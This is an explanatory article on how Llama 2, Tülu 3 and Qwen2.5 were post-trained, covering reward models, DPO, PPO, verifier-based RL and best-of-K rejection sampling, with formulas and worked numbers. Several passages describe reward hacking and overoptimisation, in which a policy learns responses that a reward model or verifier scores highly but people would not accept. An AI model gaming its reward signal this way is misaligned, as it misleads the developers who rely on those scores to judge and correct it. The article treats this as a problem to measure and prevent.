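# Rejection sampling, AI feedback and human labels in the post-training of Llama, Tülu and Qwen

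## What are the stages and kinds of feedback in post-training?

During pre-training, developers feed a large language model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions in the same style. Post-training is all the later training, which turns the base model into an assistant.

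The data for post-training come from three main sources. People write answers or say which of two answers they prefer, a scoring model or checking program picks the good answers out of many that a language model has produced, or a second language model judges answers in place of a human annotator. Three families of models, all free to download, mix these sources differently: Llama from Meta, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Tülu from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, so it and Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistants are different post-trainings of the same base. Ai2 also released its data and code and ran dozens of ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a recipe to measure its effect. Meta and Alibaba mostly describe what they did and report how the finished model scored.

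### From imitation to preference

Suppose a user asks for an explanation, suitable for a ten-year-old and in exactly three paragraphs, of why the sky is blue. In the usual order this prompt first serves for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It comes with a finished response, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that response. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

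$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In *LLAMA 2*, Meta's report on the model, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) computed the SFT loss only on the response tokens, not on the prompt. The formula is the same whether a paid annotator, a stronger model or the model itself wrote the response. The last case includes rejection sampling, in which the developer samples several responses to a prompt, keeps the best or the correct ones and runs ordinary SFT on them.

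SFT trains the model only on examples to copy, while preference training also includes examples to avoid. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the sky prompt, the chosen response might be clear and three paragraphs long, while the rejected one is correct but runs to five paragraphs and never explains the word "scattering".

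One use of such pairs is to train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Touvron and colleagues built theirs from a checkpoint of the chat model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. The loss for a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

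where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Say the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. One can read the 0.82 as the reward model's estimate of the probability that the judge would pick the chosen answer. With the scores the other way round, $\sigma(-1.5)$ is about 0.18 and the loss climbs to 1.70. Equal scores give 0.69, the loss of a coin toss.

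The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A single score can still be informative in practice. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate single answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward models' scores tracked the ratings well. Their annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and the loss subtracted a margin from the score difference, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. With an illustrative margin of 1, the pair above would have a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.20, and training would keep pushing the two scores apart. The margin improved the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model, mostly on pairs whose answers differed clearly.

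An LLM judge does a similar job, but it is a general language model that the developer prompts to rate or compare responses, without training it on the pairs in question. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and averaged each response's four ratings. It took the response with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-rated responses. If the averages were 4.5, 4.25, 3.0 and 2.0, the chosen response could lead the rejected one by as little as 0.25 points or as much as 2.5, and the training would treat both pairs alike.

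Preference labels from such a judge are called AI feedback. A reward model can reflect human feedback, AI feedback or both, because it learns to reproduce the judgements in its training pairs. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on its annotators' choices and some public preference data, while Ai2 trained a reward model on the Tülu 3 pairs, whose labels come from GPT-4o's ratings.

### Training on the preferences

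Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs directly. "Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for the model under training, seen as a source of responses. DPO needs one more ingredient, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start, known as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

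Here $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with $\beta \Delta$ in place of the score. In effect, the reward of a response is how much more likely it has become since training began. At the first step the policy and reference are identical, so both changes are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If the log-probability of the chosen response later rises by 4 and that of the rejected one falls by 6, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the difference is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the loss is 0.31. With $\beta = 0.5$ the same shift gives a difference of 5 and a loss below 0.01, so further training on the pair has almost no effect. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference than a small one does.

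The loss would also be 0.31 if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 2 and that of the rejected one by 12. DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the two responses, and both can become less likely while the gap grows. Meta guarded against this in Llama 3 by adding a small SFT-like loss term on the chosen response.

Long responses pose a separate problem because their log-probabilities are sums over more tokens, and both human and AI judges tend to favour length. Lambert and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens in its response. They tested this length-normalised DPO on one fixed set of pairs, starting from an early SFT model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. It scored 57.3 in its best setting and 46.8 in its worst, compared with 55.2 for plain DPO. This gap of about ten points between settings is larger than most changes of data produce,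 so a comparison of two data sources means little unless the developer has held the settings fixed or tuned them for both.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older route. Here the policy writes a fresh response to the prompt and the reward model scores it. The algorithm compares the score with the estimate of a further network, the value model, then makes the response more probable if it did better than the estimate and less probable if it did worse, with a limit on the size of each step. What PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

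$$r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model. Touvron and colleagues set $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At 0.01, a divergence of 30 subtracts 0.3 from the reward, so moving that far is worthwhile only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.3. They found the penalty useful for stabilizing training and reducing reward hacking, in which the policy produces responses that the reward model scores highly but people do not.

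To compare DPO with PPO, Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs they had used for DPO and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. They had not tuned the reward model and acknowledge that more effort could have improved PPO's scores, so the comparison is stronger evidence about compute requirements than about quality.

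### Verifiers, and whose responses the policy learns from

For some prompts, a program called a verifier can judge the response. It might extract the final number from a solution and compare it with a stored answer, or run unit tests on code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier in place of PPO's reward model. In Tülu 3, a correct response received a reward of 10 and any other response received 0, with the same penalty for drift.

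This signal can be narrow. For the sky prompt, a program can count three paragraphs but cannot tell whether the explanation is right, so three paragraphs about tides would earn the full reward. Lambert and colleagues saw the policy overoptimise on prompts with such constraints. Average scores also usually fell when they loosened the penalty and the policy drifted further.

Tülu 3 applied RLVR last, after SFT and DPO, and tested that order on grade-school maths. RLVR reached the same reward on the training problems from an SFT model as from a DPO model, but the policy had to move further from its starting point when it began from SFT. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better scores on the test problems.

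PPO and RLVR train the model on responses that the current policy has just written. This data is called on-policy, while responses written by other models or by people are off-policy. SFT and DPO can use either. On-policy pairs are attractive because they correct mistakes the model actually makes, whereas an off-policy pair may train it to avoid a response it would never have produced. Some data falls in between. A response from last week's version of the policy is nearly on-policy, and Lambert and colleagues count a pair as on-policy if one of its two responses comes from their SFT model. Reward models also need fresh data, because their accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those they were trained on. Touvron and colleagues therefore collected new comparisons from the latest Llama 2-Chat before each new round of training.

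### Three questions inside the word "synthetic"

Developers call data synthetic when a model produced it, but the label can apply to different parts of a training example. It helps to ask separately who or what wrote the prompt, wrote the response, and judged the response.

In a Llama 2 preference pair, an annotator writes the prompt, models generate two responses, and the same annotator picks the better one. In a typical Tülu 3 pair, the prompt comes from a real user and GPT-4o rates the responses. Both kinds of pair are partly synthetic because models write the responses. Some pairs need no judge because the way they are built determines the label. For one Tülu 3 dataset, Ai2 took a prompt with several constraints, had GPT-4o rewrite it with one constraint relaxed, and used the response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original.

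Verifiers also make the kinds of feedback harder to separate, because a language model can write the program that checks a model's responses. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2024) describes instruction-following data for which language models generated the instructions, the verification code and the unit tests for cross-checking.

Side by side, the four recipes look like this:

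| | Who wrote the prompts? | Who wrote the responses? | Who or what judged them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Annotators, after a start on public instruction data | Annotators for SFT; variants of Llama 2-Chat for preference pairs and later rounds | Annotators for pairs; reward models trained on such pairs for sampled responses |
| Llama 3 | Annotators; Llama 3 models for much of the code data | Mostly Llama 3 models; some answers written or edited by people | Annotators for pairs; a reward model, Llama 3 as judge, and code or answer checks for SFT data |
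| Tülu 3 | Users, volunteers and paid workers, through public datasets; GPT-4o for particular skills | People, GPT-4o and other strong models for SFT; a pool of models, Tülu's own among them, for pairs; the policy itself in RLVR | GPT-4o for most pairs; verifiers in RLVR |
| Qwen2.5 | Public and proprietary collections; models | Mostly Qwen models; some long texts from the pre-training data | Code execution, answer matching and critic models for SFT; the same kind of checks, with human and automated review, for DPO; people and automated labelling for the reward model |

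In every row, models write nearly all the responses being compared. The recipes differ in the last column, where Meta relied on annotators for its preference pairs and Ai2 relied on GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 is harder to classify because the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* doesn't give the shares of human and automated labels. Its last stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores several responses to the same prompt (eight, for Qwen2.5) against each other and so needs no value model.

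### Four benchmarks

Most experiments on these recipes report some of the same four tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a script compares the last number in the response with the stored answer. MATH consists of competition problems and is also scored against stored answers, but the answer is harder to extract from the response. Lambert and colleagues found that a more forgiving extraction method could raise a MATH score by up to 10 points, so scores from different developers can't safely be compared. IFEval tests whether responses meet constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and its score is the share of prompts for which the response meets all of them.

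AlpacaEval 2 tests models on open-ended requests like those of real users. A language model from the GPT-4 family compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the benchmark reports how often the tested model wins, adjusted so that longer answers gain no unfair advantage. When a developer has trained on GPT-4o's preferences, as Ai2 did, a higher score may partly reflect preferences that GPT-4o shares with the judge.

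The other three tests don't have that problem, but at least for Tülu 3, they measure skills the model was trained on. Its RLVR prompts came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and from IFEval's own list of constraint types. A gain on these tests shows that training on a skill improves that skill, but it is weaker evidence that the assistant got better at anything else.

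## How does rejection sampling work?

In rejection sampling with a reward model, the developer samples $K$ responses to each prompt $x$ from the current policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_K\}} r(x,y), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_K \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

Suppose four responses to the sky prompt score 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4. Only the one that scored 1.8 goes into the dataset, along with the winners from the other prompts. SFT on this dataset makes the winning responses and others like them more probable, and the new model writes the responses for the next round. Rejection sampling discards most of the generated text. In an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the model writes ten responses to each of 100,000 prompts and trains on 100,000 of the million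 responses.

Developers were selecting the best of several samples before they began training on the selected ones. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) credit the selection method to OpenAI's work on summaries in 2020 and on web-assisted question answering in 2021, where the best sample served as the answer. The training step appeared in STaR (2022), in which Zelikman and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) credit Yuan and colleagues with formalising the recipe as "rejection sampling fine-tuning" in 2023. That same year, Meta selected samples for Llama 2 with a reward model instead of an answer check.

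### What picks the winner

With a reward model, there is nearly always a single highest-scoring response. But the score may again be wrong for a response unlike those in the model's training pairs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the score may keep rising with length after the extra words stop helping.

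An LLM judge can apply written criteria, but judges often rate in whole numbers. If four of ten responses tie for the highest score, the choice among them is arbitrary. A judge may also miss a factual mistake that it would have made itself, which is especially concerning when the same model is both judge and policy.

A verifier usually gives only a pass or a fail, so developers keep some or all of the correct responses instead of a single best one. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct response among $K$ samples is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.1$ this is 65% for ten samples and 96% for thirty, but at $p = 0.01$ only 10% and 26%. Easy problems therefore fill the dataset unless the developer caps the number of responses per prompt, and problems the policy never solves contribute nothing.

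Verifiers also make mistakes. A script may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, or accept a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The second mistake is worst on hard problems. Suppose a verifier passes every good solution, along with the 2% of bad ones that happen to end in the right answer. If the policy solves a problem properly half the time, about 2% of the responses that pass are bad. If it solves the problem properly only 5% of the time, about 28% of them are bad, and drawing more samples doesn't lower that share.

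### Why statisticians mean something else

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. One draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow the target. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, applied this to language models. Their target is the policy that would maximise PPO's objective with penalty weight $\beta$:

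$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

They sample from the SFT model and accept a response with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. For the four sky responses and $\beta = 0.5$, the best one is always accepted, while the others have chances of about 17%, 5% and 1%. At $\beta = 5$, even the worst has a 64% chance. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the top response is accepted. Llama 2's developers and most others in the field call this rejection sampling, though best-of-$K$ selection is a more accurate name. It doesn't sample from a fixed target distribution, because the distribution of selected responses changes as $K$ grows, and it doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores.

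Liu and colleagues tried $\beta$ at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on a summarisation task and got the best win rate at 0.5. But they measured win rate with the same reward model they used for selection, so the test can't show whether softer selection protects against that model's errors.

### What ten or thirty samples buy

Suppose the scores of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution. The best of 10 responses then lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 lies 2.04 above it, so tripling the computing adds half a standard deviation. The classical upper bound for $K$ samples, which appears in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is $\sqrt{2 \log K}$. It reflects the slow growth but is too high for small $K$, at 2.15 for ten samples and 2.61 for thirty.

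These are gains in score. If score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, a response whose score is $s$ standard deviations above the mean has an expected true quality $\rho s$ standard deviations above the mean. With $\rho = 0.5$, the expected gain in true quality is half the gain in score, or 0.77 standard deviations for ten samples and 1.02 for thirty. Gao and colleagues' formula for the same case, where the score is true quality plus independent noise, uses a factor of $\rho^2$, here a quarter. The two results agree because their formula uses raw score units, and the score's standard deviation is twice that of true quality.

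An average also hides bad selections. At this correlation, roughly one in five responses selected as the best of ten is worse than the policy's average response. Only the correlation among responses to the same prompt matters here. A reward model might correlate well with quality across a test set merely because some prompts are easier than others, and still be of little use for choosing between ten answers to one prompt.

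| Samples ($K$) | Average best score, in standard deviations | True gain if correlation is 0.5 | Divergence from the policy, at most | Win rate against one sample, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.02 | 2.43 | 97% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 3.62 | 99% |

The divergence column gives the KL divergence between the distribution of the winners and that of the original policy, from the formula

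$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

with natural logarithms. For years researchers, Gao and colleagues among them, used this as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. It comes close to the truth when no two responses have the same score and every single response is so improbable that $K$ samples almost never contain a repeat. A three-paragraph explanation of the sky meets that condition easily, but a one-word answer may not. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples one draws, the winner can only become certain to be the better output, and the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69. For thirty samples the formula would give 2.43. The win rates in the last column come from their bound of $K/(K+1)$ and take the reward model itself as the judge.

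If a verifier selects the responses instead and keeps every correct one, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$ for any $K$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy solves the problem. This is 0.69 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 2.30 for one that it solves a tenth of the time. In either case, the figures describe the responses that go into the dataset. The fine-tuned model only approximates them, and may diverge more or less from the original policy.

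### When the scores are wrong

In the jointly normal case a bad reward model wastes samples but does no harm, since true quality goes on rising with $K$, only more slowly. Experiments look worse than that. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, trained smaller ones on its preferences, and selected responses with the small ones. As selection grew stricter the true score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

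$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, this $\beta$ having nothing to do with the penalty weight above. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. They had fitted the curve on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the ones that the small models had trained on, and larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) contains a worst case, built by hand, in which the reward model's errors lie so that best-of-$K$ always picks the response with the lowest true reward.

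How strict is too strict should depend on how much preference data the reward model has seen, and Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true gain can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $D$ the divergence from the original policy, $M$ the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, then, stricter selection gains nothing unless the developer also collects more comparisons, and the comparisons have to multiply for the ceiling to move much. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by something like 40%.

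They tested the rule on small Qwen3 reward models choosing among up to 8,192 responses, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. With noise-free labels, the best achievable gain grew about as $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Both studies use a larger reward model in place of human judgments, so they don't account for that model's own errors about human preferences.

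A round with 10 or 30 samples has a divergence of at most 2.4, which is mild compared with about 6 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. However, the optimization pressure adds up over rounds, because each round starts from a model already trained on the highest-scoring samples from earlier rounds.

### Losing variety, and temperature

Best-of-$K$ can make any one response at most $K$ times as probable in a round. With $K = 10$, three rounds could multiply its probability by up to a thousand, at the expense of other responses. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) showed that if a model trains only on its own selected samples, the average reward climbs to the highest level the original model could reach and its variance falls to zero, so every response with a lower score disappears. The gain in each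 round is at least proportional to the remaining variance, so training removes the variation that drives its gains. Mixing data from the original model or from people into each round keeps the divergence bounded while the reward still rises above its starting level. The proofs assume a model that can fit any distribution perfectly and a selector that usually, but not always, picks the highest score.

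Variety can also shrink when a verifier selects the samples. The approach that the model already favours will be the most common among the correct solutions, and SFT then makes it more common still. Gurung and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems that it solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They measured the share of hard problems from two other test sets that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. That share was 0.9% before training, 1.1% after training on the correct solutions among four samples per problem, and 1.8% with 64 samples. When the model first listed different approaches and then wrote one solution for each, four samples per problem gave 7.6%. Even training only on the wrong solutions from that procedure gave 5.4%. These problems were at the edge of the model's ability, where correct samples are scarce, so it would be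 rash to conclude that correctness hardly matters elsewhere.

The usual way to get more varied samples is to raise the temperature. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a value below 1 favours the most likely tokens and a value above 1 spreads probability more evenly. All $K$ responses are almost the same when the temperature is near zero, which leaves nothing to select, but if it is too high the responses are varied and mostly bad.

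The best temperature depends on $K$. For example, if a higher temperature lowers the average score by 0.3 but widens the spread from 1 to 1.3, the best of two samples drops from 0.56 to 0.43, while the best of ten improves from 1.54 to 1.70. The best temperature can also change during training, as Meta's sampling curves for Llama 2 show. In the programming experiment, four samples at a temperature of 1.5 reached 2.1%, slightly more than 64 samples at the standard temperature. Gurung and colleagues point out that temperature changes the wording more readily than the approach, which would explain why raising it worked so much less well than directly asking for different approaches.

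### Breadth and depth compared with PPO

Meta used both methods on Llama 2 and described them as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it generates $K$ responses to each prompt, while PPO generates one. PPO has more depth because it updates the policy after every batch and samples the next batch from the updated policy. For example, with 200,000 responses and $K = 10$, rejection sampling uses the same model to answer 20,000 prompts, then trains on the best response to each. With the same number of responses and Meta's batch size of 512, PPO goes through about 390 rounds of updates. If the policy develops a flaw early in training, it will show up in PPO's later batches, whereas rejection sampling can't respond to it until the next round of sampling. Shorter, more frequent rounds make rejection sampling more like PPO.

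They also handle bad responses differently. PPO makes a response that scores below expectation less likely, while rejection sampling leaves it out of the training data. If seven of ten answers to the sky prompt claim that the sky reflects the ocean, rejection sampling doesn't directly train the model against that claim. It is much simpler to run, though. PPO needs four models during training, while rejection sampling generates, scores and trains in separate steps, and the developer can read the dataset before using it.

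Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-$K$ selection at answering time, without fine-tuning on the selected answers. For the same improvement, PPO had a much larger KL divergence from the original policy. The two methods looked more alike when the true score was plotted against the small reward model's score instead, and PPO reached a higher peak true score. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't reflect the same amount of optimisation under both methods, so the figures in the table above can't be used to judge how far a PPO run can safely go.

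### Turning the losers into preference pairs

The developer has already scored the discarded samples, so any two responses to the same prompt with different scores can form a preference pair for DPO. Ten responses make up to 45 pairs. A response that passes a verifier can likewise be paired with one that fails. If scores and quality correlate at 0.5 as before, the higher-scoring response in a random pair is the worse one a third of the time, compared with about 12% of the time when the pair is the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten. Pairs with large score gaps are therefore labelled more accurately, but they may mostly teach the policy to avoid mistakes it seldom makes.

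Liu and colleagues built their pairs from samples of this kind. They drew 64 responses per prompt from a small SFT model, cut them to eight with the acceptance rule described earlier, paired them off and labelled each pair with the reward model. A large language model judged the trained policy's summaries better than the reference summaries 72% of the time. The figure was 69% for training on pairs from plain SFT samples, 54% for fine-tuning on the best sample alone, and 68% for DPO on the original human preference data, whose responses came from other models.

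Human raters and the automated judge both preferred the policy trained on the filtered samples, but they ranked the other two differently. When raters compared summaries from the three policies trained on pairs, they chose the one trained on the filtered samples 48% of the time, the one trained on the original human data 21%, and the one trained on plain samples 10%. The automated judge had put plain samples one point ahead of the human data, but that lead is too small to rely on when the judge is a model.

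## What did Llama 2 do with its human labels?

Meta bought two kinds of human label for Llama 2. It collected 27,540 written answers for SFT and 1,418,091 comparisons between two model answers, about fifty times as many. It used the comparisons to train the reward models for rejection sampling.

### Why Meta stopped paying for written answers

Touvron and colleagues began SFT with public instruction data, but found much of it too uneven in quality and not varied enough for dialogue. They set aside millions of those examples and had annotators write both prompts and answers. They report that results improved notably with far fewer examples, but give no scores. Models trained on data from different vendors also performed very differently, so the number of examples alone was a poor guide to how useful the data was.

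They then compared the annotators' answers by hand with samples from the SFT model on 180 examples. The samples were often competitive with the human answers, so Meta moved the annotation effort to comparisons. This quick check didn't measure diminishing returns. Touvron and colleagues don't say how often the model's answer was better, and they didn't test whether another 27,000 written answers would have helped. Still, if a model already writes about as well as the annotators, it has little left to learn on average by imitating them, but it can still learn from comparisons which of two good samples is better.

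The Llama 2 paper gives two further reasons for preferring comparisons to demonstrations. First, annotators write very differently from one another, and SFT trains the model to imitate the careless answers along with the careful ones. Second, even the best answers limit what the model can learn by imitation. Judging is easier than writing, so an annotator can recognise a better poem than they could have written. Meta also switched to comparisons for safety after a few thousand demonstrations, when the model's safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's. The case for comparisons is weaker for prompts where the annotator can't tell whether an answer is correct.

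### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

Meta sampled the two responses in each comparison from two variants of the model at different temperatures, which made the responses less alike. Annotators rated the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (the last option included "unsure"). The conversations averaged 3.9 turns, more than in any of the public preference datasets Meta used.

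The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 as Meta brought in more annotators and they got faster. Annotators started with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones. Meta didn't publish the cost, but Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter article, put it at about $8 million, or a little under $6 per comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names cost and the need for on-policy responses as the two main challenges with preference data. Keeping the responses on-policy raises the cost, because it means paying annotators again each time the model changes.

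New comparisons also became harder to make as the model improved, because annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. The later batches were more relevant to the current model, but many of their labels were closer to random.

### One reward model for helpfulness, one for safety

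Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each, since a response can be helpful but unsafe, such as instructions for making a bomb. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data from its safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model's training data were 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and a public Anthropic dataset, and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data were especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, where safety alone can't determine which is better.

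Meta had used the public datasets as a stopgap while it collected its own comparisons. They contain about 1.5 million pairs, slightly more than Meta's own collection, and one small dataset is synthetic. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from keeping the public data and hoped it would make reward hacking less likely, but they didn't measure whether it did.

Safety annotators also recorded which responses were safe. In 18% of the pairs only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. The safety labels matter because the usual loss depends only on score differences, so it can't teach the reward model that two unsafe responses should both score low. When Meta added a loss term that trained the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, the share of unsafe responses it identified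 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy at picking the annotator's choice rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

Those accuracies come from comparisons that Meta held out of training, 1,000 from each batch. For the final models, they break down by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response:

| Share of pairs where the reward model agreed with the annotator | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
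|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The overall accuracy for helpfulness is low partly because close pairs were common. If the four ratings had been equally frequent, the same model would have averaged 66%. No model could score near 100% on pairs that the annotators could hardly separate, so the first column matters most, as Touvron and colleagues argue. Even in that column, the helpfulness model disagreed with the annotator on about one pair in five. Under the normal model used above for best-of-$K$, 63.2% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 between the score and the annotator's judgement.

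The margin term in the loss accounts for little of this. The larger version of the term raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which Touvron and colleagues flag as a possible problem for PPO, which can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

Meta gave the same test to GPT-4, with a one-line request to choose the better of two answers. Its choice matched the annotators' on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. Meta's reward models predicted these annotators' choices better. Some gap was to be expected, because the reward models had been trained on choices made under the same guidelines, while GPT-4 had only the one-line request. The test does not show whether GPT-4's labels would have trained a worse assistant, a question that later experiments by other developers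 address.

The safety reward model was more specialised than the helpfulness model. The helpfulness model reached 62.8% accuracy on safety pairs, 1.7 points behind the safety model, while the safety model was 7 points behind on helpfulness pairs. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the two goals conflict and would confuse a single reward model, but they give no accuracy for one trained on all the data.

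Meta also trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of the weekly data. Larger models were more accurate for the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when the data ran out, so Meta could have expected more comparisons to improve the reward model further. But Meta added the data in the order it was collected, so the largest training sets also included the newest responses. The final three batches contain 45% of all the comparisons. Some of the late gain may have come from newer responses rather than more comparisons. To separate the two effects, Meta would have needed to compare reward models trained on equal amounts of old and new data. Touvron and colleagues expected improvements in the reward model to carry over directly to the chat model, but they didn't plot the chat model's quality against the number of comparisons.

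### From V1 to V5

Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, V1 to V5, on this feedback. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling. For V5 it ran rejection sampling and then PPO on the result. Each round used the latest model and the best available reward model. Training for each new version started from the base model, so the gains of earlier rounds carried over through the selected answers, not the model's parameters.

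Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples. The versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters trained on the best of its samples. This data was off-policy for them, so they could learn from answers they might never have produced themselves. Touvron and colleagues left the study of this distillation's effect for future work.

The Llama 2 paper plots the highest and median reward for up to 100 samples per prompt, but doesn't give $K$, the number of samples per prompt used in training. The curves affected how Meta sampled. For an RLHF version of the model (reinforcement learning from human feedback, Meta's term for both rejection sampling and PPO), the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. The best temperature was different for the SFT model, so Meta recommends readjusting it as training proceeds.

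One likely reason is that the training had made the model's answers more alike, though not on every prompt. Touvron and colleagues took ten creative and ten factual prompts and sampled 25 responses to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. On creative prompts, such as writing a poem, later versions of the model still gave more varied answers at higher temperatures. On factual prompts, such as naming a country's capital, they increasingly gave the same answer whatever the temperature, which is mostly desirable because such questions have one right answer.

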